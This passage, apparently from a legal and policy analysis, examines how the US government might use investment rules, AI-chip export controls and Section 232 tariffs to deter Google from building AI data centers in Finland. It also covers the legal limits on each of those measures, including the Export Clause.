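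Clinton's ban on Burma was less strict because it covered only new investment. The American oil company Unocal therefore kept its share in a gas pipeline project it had already joined. Trump could copy that approach and exempt Hamina, but his officials would have to decide what counts as new. If Google had signed a power contract for Muhos, bought the land and poured the foundations before the order, it would argue that the investment already existed.

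Google probably could not make the US government pay for its losses. After Reagan's Libya order, American engineers who had to leave jobs with a Libyan oil company claimed that the government had taken their employment contracts. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Chang v. United States* (1988). An owner who lost a building might have a better case than the engineers did, but courts have generally been unsympathetic to claims over economic sanctions.

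Forcing Google to sell would also work against Trump's stated purpose. The data center would stay in Finland, its new owner might well be foreign, and the order would not create a data center in the United States.

### How Congress could end the emergency

An emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal is easy. Roberts noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, including the first, which President Jimmy Carter declared during the Iranian hostage crisis.

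Congress can end a national emergency sooner by passing a joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019, Congress voted to end the national emergency Trump had declared over the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

Even after the November election, early results suggest Democrats would still need about 35 House Republicans and 13 Republican senators to override a veto. Kavanaugh argued that Congress has other ways to push back, because each chamber can refuse to approve the money an agency needs. Democrats could try to add a ban on enforcing the data center order to a spending bill, but they would need Trump's signature on that too, and might have to risk a government shutdown to get it.

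### The outbound investment rules

The government already restricts some American investments abroad, and Trump's policy might be added to those rules. They began with Executive Order 14105 in August 2023, in which Biden declared an IEEPA emergency over countries that use American money and expertise to develop sensitive technology for their militaries and spies. Biden named only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025.

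In December 2025, Congress put the program into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The Treasury can now restrict these investments without a declared emergency, though the law expires after seven years. Congress added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries covered. It also added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the original three fields of chips, quantum technology and AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026).

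The rules cover purchases of shares, some loans, joint ventures and the building of new operations. Investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, reportable or unaffected, and officials do not approve deals one at a time. A reportable deal can go ahead, but the investor must tell the Treasury about it. The Treasury can force the sale of a banned investment. Investors sent in about 100 reports in the first 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

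The Treasury published a proposed replacement for the current outbound investment rules on 22 October 2026. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) and Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* summarize the main changes.

| | Rules in force | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia |
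| AI | Ban for certain uses, such as military ones, or for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations; reports for some others | Ban for every AI system |
| Chips | Ban or report, depending on the type | More bans, and reports for all other chips |
| Data center hardware | Ban for powerful supercomputers | New bans for optical parts, and reports for fast connections between computers |
| Biotechnology | Not covered | Ban for a wide range of work |

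*US Treasury drops Venezuela from countries facing outbound US investment restrictions* (Shalal, 2026) reports that the proposed AI investment ban is broad because the Treasury doubted it could keep distinguishing the most advanced models from the rest. The proposal applies the term "super intelligence system" to almost anything that runs on an AI model, including a delivery robot. It exempts publicly traded shares and deals under $50,000, and lets investors request an exemption in the national interest. The Treasury dropped Venezuela from the list of restricted countries because US forces captured Maduro in January and his government no longer exists.

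### What it would take to reach Finland

The current outbound investment rules would probably ban Google from running a large AI data center in China through a new subsidiary. The rules cover companies in China that install a supercomputer above a certain power, as the law firm Covington (2025) notes. The threshold is 100 petaflops, or 100 million billion high-precision calculations a second, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet, which a few thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach.

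The same building in Finland is outside the rules, which apply only to transactions linked to a listed country. Finland is not on the list, and Google's subsidiary there has an American owner. The rules also exempt some transactions between an American parent and the foreign companies it controls, and that exemption could cover much of the money Google sends to Finland.

The Treasury could not fix this alone. The COINS Act lets it add technologies after consulting Congress and taking public comments, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). It can also add kinds of transactions, but only if they contribute to the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber abilities of a listed country. Congress chose the countries, and it would have to add Finland or remove the requirement that a hostile country be involved before the Treasury could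 use the act against Google's project.

Trump could instead amend the list of countries in Biden's order, since a president set it. But the order defines a country of concern as one with a long-term strategy to develop sensitive technology in ways that threaten American security. To add a NATO ally, Trump would have to claim that it has such a strategy, or rewrite the definition and declare a new emergency. He would then face the same objections as with any other IEEPA order.

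The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on investments* (2025) applies the COINS Act's ban to an American company "including its controlled foreign entities". Congress could still use similar wording to cover subsidiaries in a law on overseas data centers.

The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to finish its new rules, and public comments close on 7 December 2026. Courts can strike down a final rule that the public could not have foreseen from the proposal. This proposal is about investments tied to hostile countries, so adding a ban on data centers in friendly countries to the final rules would be legally risky. A month before Trump's threat, Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of investment security, told Shalal that the program was meant to monitor and potentially stop investments that put national security at risk.

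The proposed rules could affect a Finnish project in one unusual case. They would cover a company anywhere in the world if a Chinese company or citizen could direct its management through shares, a contract or some other arrangement. Suppose Google wanted to buy a stake in a Finnish data center developer that also built AI software, and a Chinese investor controlled the developer's board. The Treasury could ban the purchase, but Google could then find another partner or build the data center itself.

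## Export controls on the chips a data center needs

Trump could also use export controls to keep AI chips out of Google's data centers in Finland. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can require a license to send advanced chips abroad without a new law or a national emergency, and courts can review very little of what it decides. But the rule BIS put into force on 19 November 2026, the day before Trump spoke, does the opposite of what he threatened by giving American companies an advantage over foreign ones in several countries.

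### Why chips give the government control

An AI data center runs on thousands of specialized processors. American companies design most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so a chip can travel from Taiwan to Finland without entering the United States. BIS can still control it under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in factories whose essential equipment depends on it. Factories that make leading AI chips rely on such equipment. The rule applies to advanced chips going anywhere in the world, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the new controls by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

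Google's own TPUs fall under the foreign direct product rule too, but Google doesn't currently need a license to send them to Finland. BIS requires licenses only for particular combinations of product, destination, buyer and use. It began controlling advanced AI chips in October 2022, targeting China.

Chip controls would not stop every data center. Much of the work behind Search, Maps and YouTube runs on ordinary processors, which these controls do not cover. If BIS refused to let AI chips into Finland, Google could still build in Kajaani, but it might have to run Gemini for Europeans from somewhere else. The AI chips already in Hamina could stay there until Google needed to replace them.

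### What the export control law allows

BIS gets most of its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act allows controls that protect national security or significantly further foreign policy, after officials consider the cost to the American economy. Its more specific purposes include keeping technology out of hostile military programs and strengthening the US defense industry. The law it replaced also allowed export limits to prevent shortages at home, but ECRA does not list that purpose.

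The act covers exports, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. It lets BIS control what Americans do abroad only in a few areas, such as work on weapons or for foreign intelligence services. Those areas don't include building a data center in Muhos, so BIS would have to restrict the chips instead.

An exporter applies to BIS for a license, and the Defense, State and Energy departments can review the application. An executive order gives the agencies 90 days to settle it or send it to the president, though difficult cases can take longer. BIS tells applicants in advance how it will treat each kind of export. It may review applications case by case, or start from a presumption that it will deny them. It can also attach conditions to a license, such as limits on who may use the chips. (The Trump administration has sought payments from chipmakers in connection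 with licenses, which raises a separate legal problem.)

A company that loses has little chance in court. Most challenges to federal regulations rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to take public comments and lets judges strike down unreasonable decisions. ECRA exempts BIS from those requirements. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department cited ECRA when it issued the November rule without asking for comments first.

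Courts can still hear claims that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, though claims that it exceeded its powers are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that BIS could not restrict exports to it over alleged forced labor, because the law did not mention human rights as a reason for such restrictions. A federal appeals court refused to suspend the restriction because any mistake by the agency was not obvious enough. *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision requiring judges to interpret statutes for themselves, would help Google less here than in a tax case, because the Supreme Court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act.

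Google could also argue under the major questions doctrine that Congress never authorized BIS to decide where American companies build, but its chances would be as uncertain as they would be in a challenge to an IEEPA order.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's first controls covered only the physical chips, so Chinese companies could still rent computing power in other countries. BIS had concluded in 2009 that selling access to computers over the internet was not an export, and repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

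The new rule mostly works around that old position. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad if it knows the data center will give significant computing power to a company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran or Russia. The bureau will review applications case by case. If a data center starts serving such a customer after the chips arrive, the change can also require a license. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, might therefore use rented chips to choose videos, but the data center would need a license before ByteDance trained a large chatbot on those chips.

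"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP this way:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and BIS uses whichever number format gives the highest result. Nvidia's B200 chip performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 36,000. The threshold therefore equals the combined TPP of 333 of these chips, and five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks exceed it. That is tiny by the standards of the leading AI companies. Google can connect 9,216 of its Ironwood TPUs in a single system, with a combined TPP about 28 times the threshold.

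Companies cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between nearby buildings, or between countries, if the sites are "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese customer rents 200 B200s in Norway and another 200 in Iceland. Each group has a TPP of 7.2 million, which is under the limit, but if the sites are linked, they count together as 14.4 million.

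Data centers that already provide this much computing to covered customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a license. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still change the threshold or the definition of linked sites.

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher risk that chips there will be diverted. The requirement doesn't cover chips for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, provided that the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

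The table shows when a shipment of advanced chips needs a license.

| Who will use the chips, and where | For its own services | To rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Google in Finland | No | Yes |
| Google in Malaysia | No, if the supplier files reports | Yes |
| A Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese company in Finland | Yes | Yes |

A Malaysian company therefore needs permission for chips that Google can install in Malaysia without permission. Trump's threat would have penalized Google for installing them there.

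### How companies and Congress reacted

The rule disrupted sales within days. Deutscher cited a Financial Times report that at least two chipmakers had suspended some shipments. Nvidia then told server manufacturers, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop sending machines with its chips to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026). The companies were still working out how to comply, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the rule had delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

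The controls also affect data centers in Norway and Iceland, where the British company Nscale rents Nvidia chips to ByteDance. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nscale now needs a license to continue. ByteDance provided nearly three quarters of Nscale's revenue last year. If the arrangement has to end, the Australian bank Macquarie can demand early repayment of a $332 million loan, according to CFi.CN's *美AI芯片管制升级威胁Nscale数十亿融资扩张* (2026). Nscale says it could find other customers, and it has since signed large contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic. Norway and Iceland are both NATO members, so BIS is already willing to restrict data centers in allied countries. However, it imposed this restriction because of who the customer was, and Google will be the main user of its own computing capacity in Finland.

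The rule has support in Congress, where John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, called it an important step (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discusses the consequences for industry and for competition with China. Neither the rule nor these responses treated American companies' own use of chips in Europe as the problem.

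BIS has a stronger legal position when it stops a chip from leaving Taiwan than when it tells a Norwegian data center whom to serve afterward. The law firm Morrison Foerster called BIS's assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier rental deals "contestable". In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate cloud access directly. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the vote partly to a perceived gap in the agency's powers. The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill.

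In its announcement, BIS also credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. If the White House can have BIS issue a chip rule written elsewhere, it could do the same with a rule on American data centers.

### A quota for computing at home

The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have required some American companies to keep a share of their AI computing in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. It required a license to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies, and capped the number of chips that most other countries could receive.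 Finland was one of 18 allies with the best terms.

The Diffusion Rule offered cloud companies a way to avoid applying for a series of licenses. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had created an advance approval for trusted foreign data centers. The Diffusion Rule added a "universal" version that let an approved company build in most of the world. In return, an American company had to divide its AI computing power as follows. The last column assumes the company owns one million identical chips.

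| Location | Share of computing power | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| All countries outside the US and the 18 allies | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one of those countries | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

This company could have put 500,000 chips in Finland if it had none in any other foreign country. If it was already at the 50 percent limit, it would have needed to add one chip at home for every new one abroad. For a minimum home share *q*, the general formula is:

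maximum chips abroad = chips at home × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

Trump could set a higher share. At 80 percent, a company with 800,000 chips in the United States could have 200,000 abroad. To add another 100,000 in Kajaani, it would first have to add 400,000 at home.

Even an 80 percent quota might not stop Google from expanding in Finland. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in early 2026 to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year, and the Finnish plan averages €6.5 billion a year, or roughly 4 percent of that. Google does not publish how its AI computing is divided among countries, but if 85 percent is in the United States, it could meet the quota and still have room to expand abroad. A quota would be better suited to keeping most AI computing in America than to blocking a particular project.

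The Diffusion Rule's quota was also easier to avoid than it looks from the percentages alone, because it applied only to companies that wanted the universal approval. An American company that built only in allied countries, such as Finland, could have used a separate exception for its chips instead.

BIS never enforced any of this. Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025 and with the rest from January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before the first deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS did not formally remove most of the regulations, including the worldwide license requirement, until November 2026. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which it would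 need to control Google's chips in Finland.

### Putting American buyers first

Congress also considered favoring computing at home through the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under arms embargoes. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill. Amazon and Microsoft supported the idea, and Nvidia opposed it. The Senate included it in its annual defense bill in October 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final law that December. It does not appear to have passed since, and any version still pending will expire on 3 January 2027.

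The administration adopted a similar priority in a January 2026 regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the agency's presumption of denying licenses for certain chips going to China and Macau and introduced case-by-case review. The version in the Federal Register lists conditions that protect US supply. The seller must show that the exports will not divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Its shipments of a product to China and Macau also cannot exceed half of its shipments for use in the United States.

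The GAIN AI Act would have put Google near the front of the line for chips because it is an American buyer. The January regulation counts chips by where companies use them, which is closer to what Trump wants. BIS could apply the same ratio to Finland and let Google install one chip there for every two it installed in the United States, but Google spends so much at home that it could probably meet that condition easily. Neither measure would make Google wait for its own TPUs, since it orders those for itself.

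### What BIS would have to change to stop Google

BIS could start by adding Finland to its list of five countries. The November rule lets the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, designate more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Adding Finland alone would not affect Google, because the exclusion for American companies would still apply. BIS would also have to remove that exclusion, at least for Finland, and adopt a policy of denying licenses.

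Google might respond by renting AI chips from a Finnish or British company. BIS could prevent this by reusing its wording on remote access. The November rule covers data centers that provide computing "to or for" Chinese companies, and a new rule could cover data centers abroad that provide it to or for American companies. This would be a simpler way to handle renting than a construction tax, which would require tracing the spending of the data center's owner. It would also treat Google in Finland much as the current rule treats ByteDance, except that the government would presumably refuse Google's applications instead of considering each one.

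This could happen quickly. BIS released the November rule on a Monday and it took effect that Thursday, with a limited exception for shipments already in transit. If BIS did the same to Google in early 2027, most of the chips for the new sites would still be outside Finland. Google could try to ship them early, but it would need somewhere to install them, and chips lose value in storage.

### Is an ally a security risk?

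BIS would have to give a national security or foreign policy reason for the change, and Trump's remark about China suggests which one it might try first. That reason is as weak here as it would be under IEEPA. If Google rented large numbers of chips in Finland to a Chinese company, the November rule would already require a license.

Smuggling is a somewhat better argument. Finland shares a border of about 1,340 kilometers with Russia, and in 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned two Finnish companies for sending electronics to Russia. That could justify checks on small resellers, but it would be a weak reason to stop Google from installing chips in its own guarded buildings. It is especially weak while the government lets American companies do so in Malaysia, which it considers a higher risk.

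The government could also argue that AI chips are scarce and that each one installed in Finland is one fewer for Texas. This argument is closer to Trump's real complaint, and ECRA's language about strengthening the defense industry gives it some support. But Google's engineers in California can use computers in Finland, so the United States still gets some of the benefit of chips installed there. Chips kept at home could also sit idle for lack of electricity when they would have run in Finland. Since Congress left domestic shortages out of ECRA's purposes, officials would need to explain why this shortage threatened security rather than just inconveniencing American buyers.

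Google could also cite ECRA, which calls for controls that make it easier for American forces to work with NATO allies and recognizes that controls are most effective when several countries adopt them. The United States depends on the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and they would have less reason to cooperate if Washington used the same system to pull investment out of Europe. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would also have to reconcile the policy with its announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which committed the government to promoting American technology around the world.

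A judge might find the government's case weak and still uphold the rule, because ECRA bars courts from reviewing whether BIS acted reasonably. Google would have to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its authority under the statute. It would have a much better chance if the agency's written justification mentioned jobs or American building permits than if it cited only smuggling and competition with China.

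## Charging for chips at the border

BIS can stop a chip from going to Finland, but Trump spoke of making companies pay. His administration already collects money on AI chips that Nvidia sells to China, without a new tax law. It makes Nvidia send the chips from Taiwan to the United States first, then charges an import tariff when they arrive. No court appears to have ruled on this arrangement. Doing the same with chips for Google's data centers in Finland would be even harder to defend, and a tariff would collect nothing on chips that went there without passing through the United States.

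### From 15 percent to 25 percent

In April 2025 the administration barred Nvidia from selling the H20 to China, a chip the company had made less powerful to comply with earlier export rules. It later relented, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia could have its licenses if it gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. AMD, which makes competing chips, got similar terms. Fortune (2025) quoted Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, who considered the payment an ordinary tax under another name and doubted it would last. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, said it was in effect an export tax.

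Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told Congress he had informed the administration that Nvidia would not pay the 15 percent because he saw no legal basis for the charge, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026). News reports had treated the 15 percent as an agreement. Gooding (2026), in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, reports that Teter testified under oath on 2 December, and describes the payment as something the administration expected. There seems to be no public record of either company paying it.

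In December 2025 Trump offered to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 if the United States received a larger share of the sales, 25 percent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Trump had asked for 50 percent, Huang had suggested 15, and Trump had decided on 25 (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

This time the administration used a statute to support the charge. On 14 January 2026 Trump put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of a product after the commerce secretary finds that those imports threaten national security. His proclamation, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), cites a finding that the country fully manufactures only about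 10 percent of the chips it needs. The next day BIS relaxed its policy on exporting such chips to China, provided that an American laboratory tests them first.

### The detour through the United States

An H200 now reaches a Chinese customer as follows:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. The seller ships it to the United States and pays the 25 percent tariff.
3. An independent laboratory checks that the chip does not exceed the performance limits for China.
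4. The seller exports it to China under a BIS license.

The tariff on $100 million of chips is $25 million. Importers who re-export foreign goods can often get the duty refunded, which is called drawback, but the proclamation rules that out.

The proclamation may have left a gap, though, because it charges chips "entered for consumption", meaning formally brought into the American market. Companies can normally hold goods in a foreign trade zone, a site that customs law treats as outside US customs territory, and re-export them without paying duty. Neither the proclamation nor U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* clearly stops a seller from having chips tested inside such a zone. Sellers seem to be paying the duty anyway, perhaps because their licenses require it.

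### What the government has collected

The money was slow to arrive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April 2026 that no H200s had gone to China, according to *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). By November, files released by a House committee showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 of them, Cameron reports.

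The only public estimate of the proceeds seems to come from *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal* (Taylor, 2026). Miles Taylor, a former Trump official who became a critic, found $955 million in tariffs on this class of chips in customs statistics through early November. At a 25 percent rate, that corresponds to about $3.8 billion of chips. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter that ended in October, and Taylor estimates that its sales account for $600 million to $820 million of the tariffs. The customs figure is the amount the government assessed, and it may end up keeping a different amount. Taylor found no official account of where the money went.

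Nobody appears to have sued to overturn the tariff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) mentions one related case, in which two Nvidia shareholders asked a Delaware court in January for access to company records. Nvidia could challenge the tariff, but it has little reason to, because if the government lost, it might refuse the company's licenses. Huang told lawmakers that the chance to compete in China was "a big gift".

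Congress may investigate first. On 12 November Senator Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees, told Lutnick to preserve his department's records. In their letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they called the arrangement an apparent "unconstitutional export tax system". Democrats will control both committees from January and could then issue subpoenas. The tariff remains in force for now.

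### Why the Constitution forbids export taxes

The Export Clause reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." It binds Congress as well as the president, so even a new statute could not authorize a tax on exports.

The Supreme Court has applied the clause strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), IBM objected to paying a federal tax on foreign insurers' premiums for policies that covered its exports. The government argued that the clause should allow the tax because it did not single out exports. The Court followed a 1915 ruling that a tax on insuring exports was in effect a tax on the exports themselves. It held that Congress cannot tax goods in the course of export, even with a tax that treats exports and other goods alike.

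In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court considered a charge of 0.125 percent of the value of cargo passing through American ports, which the government called a fee for using harbors. The Court unanimously struck it down for exports because the value of cargo is a poor measure of how much harbor service it needs. A million dollars' worth of computer chips fits in a few boxes, while a million dollars' worth of coal can take up much of a ship, but the charge on each would be $1,250. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* quotes the Court's conclusion that the charge "bears the indicia of a tax". The tariff on H200s is 25 percent, 200 times the rate of the harbor charge.

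The clause protects only goods exported "from any State", so it would not stop Congress from taxing a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Kajaani, Finland. A server assembled in Texas and shipped to Kajaani, however, is an American export. If Congress taxed companies for installing chips overseas, as discussed earlier, Google could argue that taxing that server was unconstitutional.

### The ban on license fees

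ECRA bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with" filing or reviewing an export license application. Unlike the Export Clause, this ban covers licenses for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Finland. Only Congress, not the president, could repeal the ban.

Former officials raised the problem as soon as they heard about the 15 percent. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted one of them, a lawyer named Kendler, who considered the legal authority "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process. An article in Lawfare calls the arrangement illegal because a percentage of sales revenue is a fee. No court seems to have interpreted the ban on fees. The words "in connection with" are broad enough to cover a charge that officials collect under another law, but a judge might apply them only to what BIS itself charges applicants.

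### Could the government call it something else?

Companies may give money to the Treasury, so if Nvidia had offered the payment freely, it would be neither a tax nor a fee. But Trump made the licenses conditional on payment, and Teter's testimony is strong evidence that Nvidia did not volunteer. Taylor also reports that Huang told lawmakers the 25 percent is "not a revenue share, and it's not an agreement", and that he described it as a regulation.

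Courts have ordered refunds in similar circumstances. In *Suwannee Steamship Co. v. United States* (1960), a shipowner had paid a federal agency for approval to transfer a ship to a foreign owner. The Court of Claims ruled for the shipowner because Congress had not authorized the agency to charge for its approval. A "voluntary" payment from Google in exchange for chip licenses would face the same objection.

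The government could instead defend the charge as a user fee, which the Export Clause allows if the payment matches a service. In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), the Supreme Court upheld a charge of 25 cents for a stamp on each package of tobacco meant for export. The stamp helped prevent fraud, and its price did not depend on the tobacco's value. A 25 percent tariff is not tied to the cost of testing a chip. Even if the charge did pay for reviewing a license application, ECRA would forbid it.

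An import duty is the strongest of these defenses. Unlike IEEPA, Section 232 has allowed charges on imports since the 1976 *Algonquin* decision. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies could avoid the tariff by making the chips in the United States, which would serve the law's purpose. TSMC already has a factory in Arizona.

But sellers would send these chips straight to China if the government didn't require them to be tested in the United States first. Chips that stay in the United States are mostly exempt, even though they make up the dependence on imports that Trump complained about. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the measure as a tariff on chips "not intended for use in the United States". Whatever the government calls it, a judge could reasonably conclude that it taxes chips because the seller means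 to export them.

Google would have a stronger case than Nvidia. The laboratory checks that an H200 is not too powerful for China, but BIS sets no such performance limit for Google's own chips in Hamina, Finland. If BIS required Google to send those chips through Texas first, the laboratory would have nothing useful to test, and officials would struggle to give any reason for the detour other than collecting money.

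### $1 billion of chips for Finland

The table shows what Google would owe on $1 billion of AI chips sent by different routes. The last column assumes Trump extends the 25 percent tariff to all AI chips but keeps the current exemptions.

| Route | Tariff today | Tariff on all AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Finland | None | None |
| Taiwan to Finland, with formal entry and testing in the US | $250 million for H200s, none for Google's Ironwood TPUs | $250 million |
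| Taiwan to a large AI data center in Texas | None | None |

Google would owe no tariff on chips shipped directly to Finland, whatever the rate, because a tariff applies only to goods entering the United States. For the tariff to apply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to require a license for chips going to Finland and require those chips to pass through the United States first.

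Today's tariff doesn't apply to Ironwood because the proclamation covers only two narrow ranges of performance, measured by the same TPP formula as the export controls. A chip is covered only if its TPP is between 14,000 and 17,500 or between 20,800 and 21,100, and its memory speed is in a matching range. The H200 is in the lower range and AMD's MI325X is in the upper one. Ironwood's TPP of about 37,000 is above both. Trump could widen the ranges by proclamation under Section 232, because the commerce secretary's finding covered semiconductors generally.

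### Taking away an exemption

A tariff could still put pressure on Google through the chips it imports for its American data centers. The January proclamation exempts seven kinds of use in the United States:

- large AI data centers
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- startups
- consumer electronics
- civil industry
- the public sector

Lutnick can add others that strengthen the American technology supply chain. To count as a US data center, a site must need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI.

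Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 almost untouched by the tariff, and credits the data center exemption. A 25 percent tariff on all of them would have come to about $36 billion. Many of the newest chips, however, would have fallen outside the tariff's performance ranges even without the exemption.

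Trump could extend the tariff to all AI chips, then let a company keep its exemption only if it stopped building data centers abroad. The proclamation already anticipates broader chip tariffs later, with better terms for companies that invest in American chip production. Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would not pay tariffs, but those that did not build there should expect them, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

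If Google imported $50 billion of chips a year for its American sites, losing the exemption would cost it $12.5 billion a year, more than its planned annual spending in Finland. Google might well abandon Muhos and Vaala to keep the exemption.

But carrying out the threat would work against Trump's aim. The tariff would make Google's next data center in Texas more expensive without changing the cost of the one in Kajaani. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) cites a June estimate by the trade group CCIA that applying the tariff to data centers would cost the US economy $90 billion a year, with roughly $450 billion of planned capacity canceled, delayed or built elsewhere. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), published in October, puts the cost at about $180 billion a year if the tariffs also covered servers.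 CCIA represents technology companies that would pay the tariff, so its figures may be high, but it is hard to dispute that the tariff would encourage companies to build elsewhere.

Google would also argue that the condition has nothing to do with imports. Section 232 deals with threats from goods entering the country, and a data center in Vaala, Finland, brings no chips into the United States. If Google sends chips directly to Finland instead of to Texas, American imports fall.

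Judges have usually given presidents wide latitude under this law. In *Transpacific Steel v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court let Trump double the steel tariff for Turkey alone. But he had linked that increase to the amount of steel entering the country. A tariff based on where an importer had built data centers would go further. Since *Loper Bright*, the government can no longer count on judges to defer to its reading of the statute.

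The data center exemption still seems to be in place. Lutnick was due to give Trump a report on the market for data center chips by 1 July, and the department had not published one by late August, according to Stan. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relayed a report that officials were considering broader tariffs and might scrap the exemption. As of early December, they appear not to have decided to scrap it.

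### Other tariff laws

In 2026, Trump has used or proposed using three other tariff laws. Each requires something that Google's project lacks, such as an import or an unfair practice by a foreign country.

| Law | What it allows | Status in late 2026 | Problem in Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
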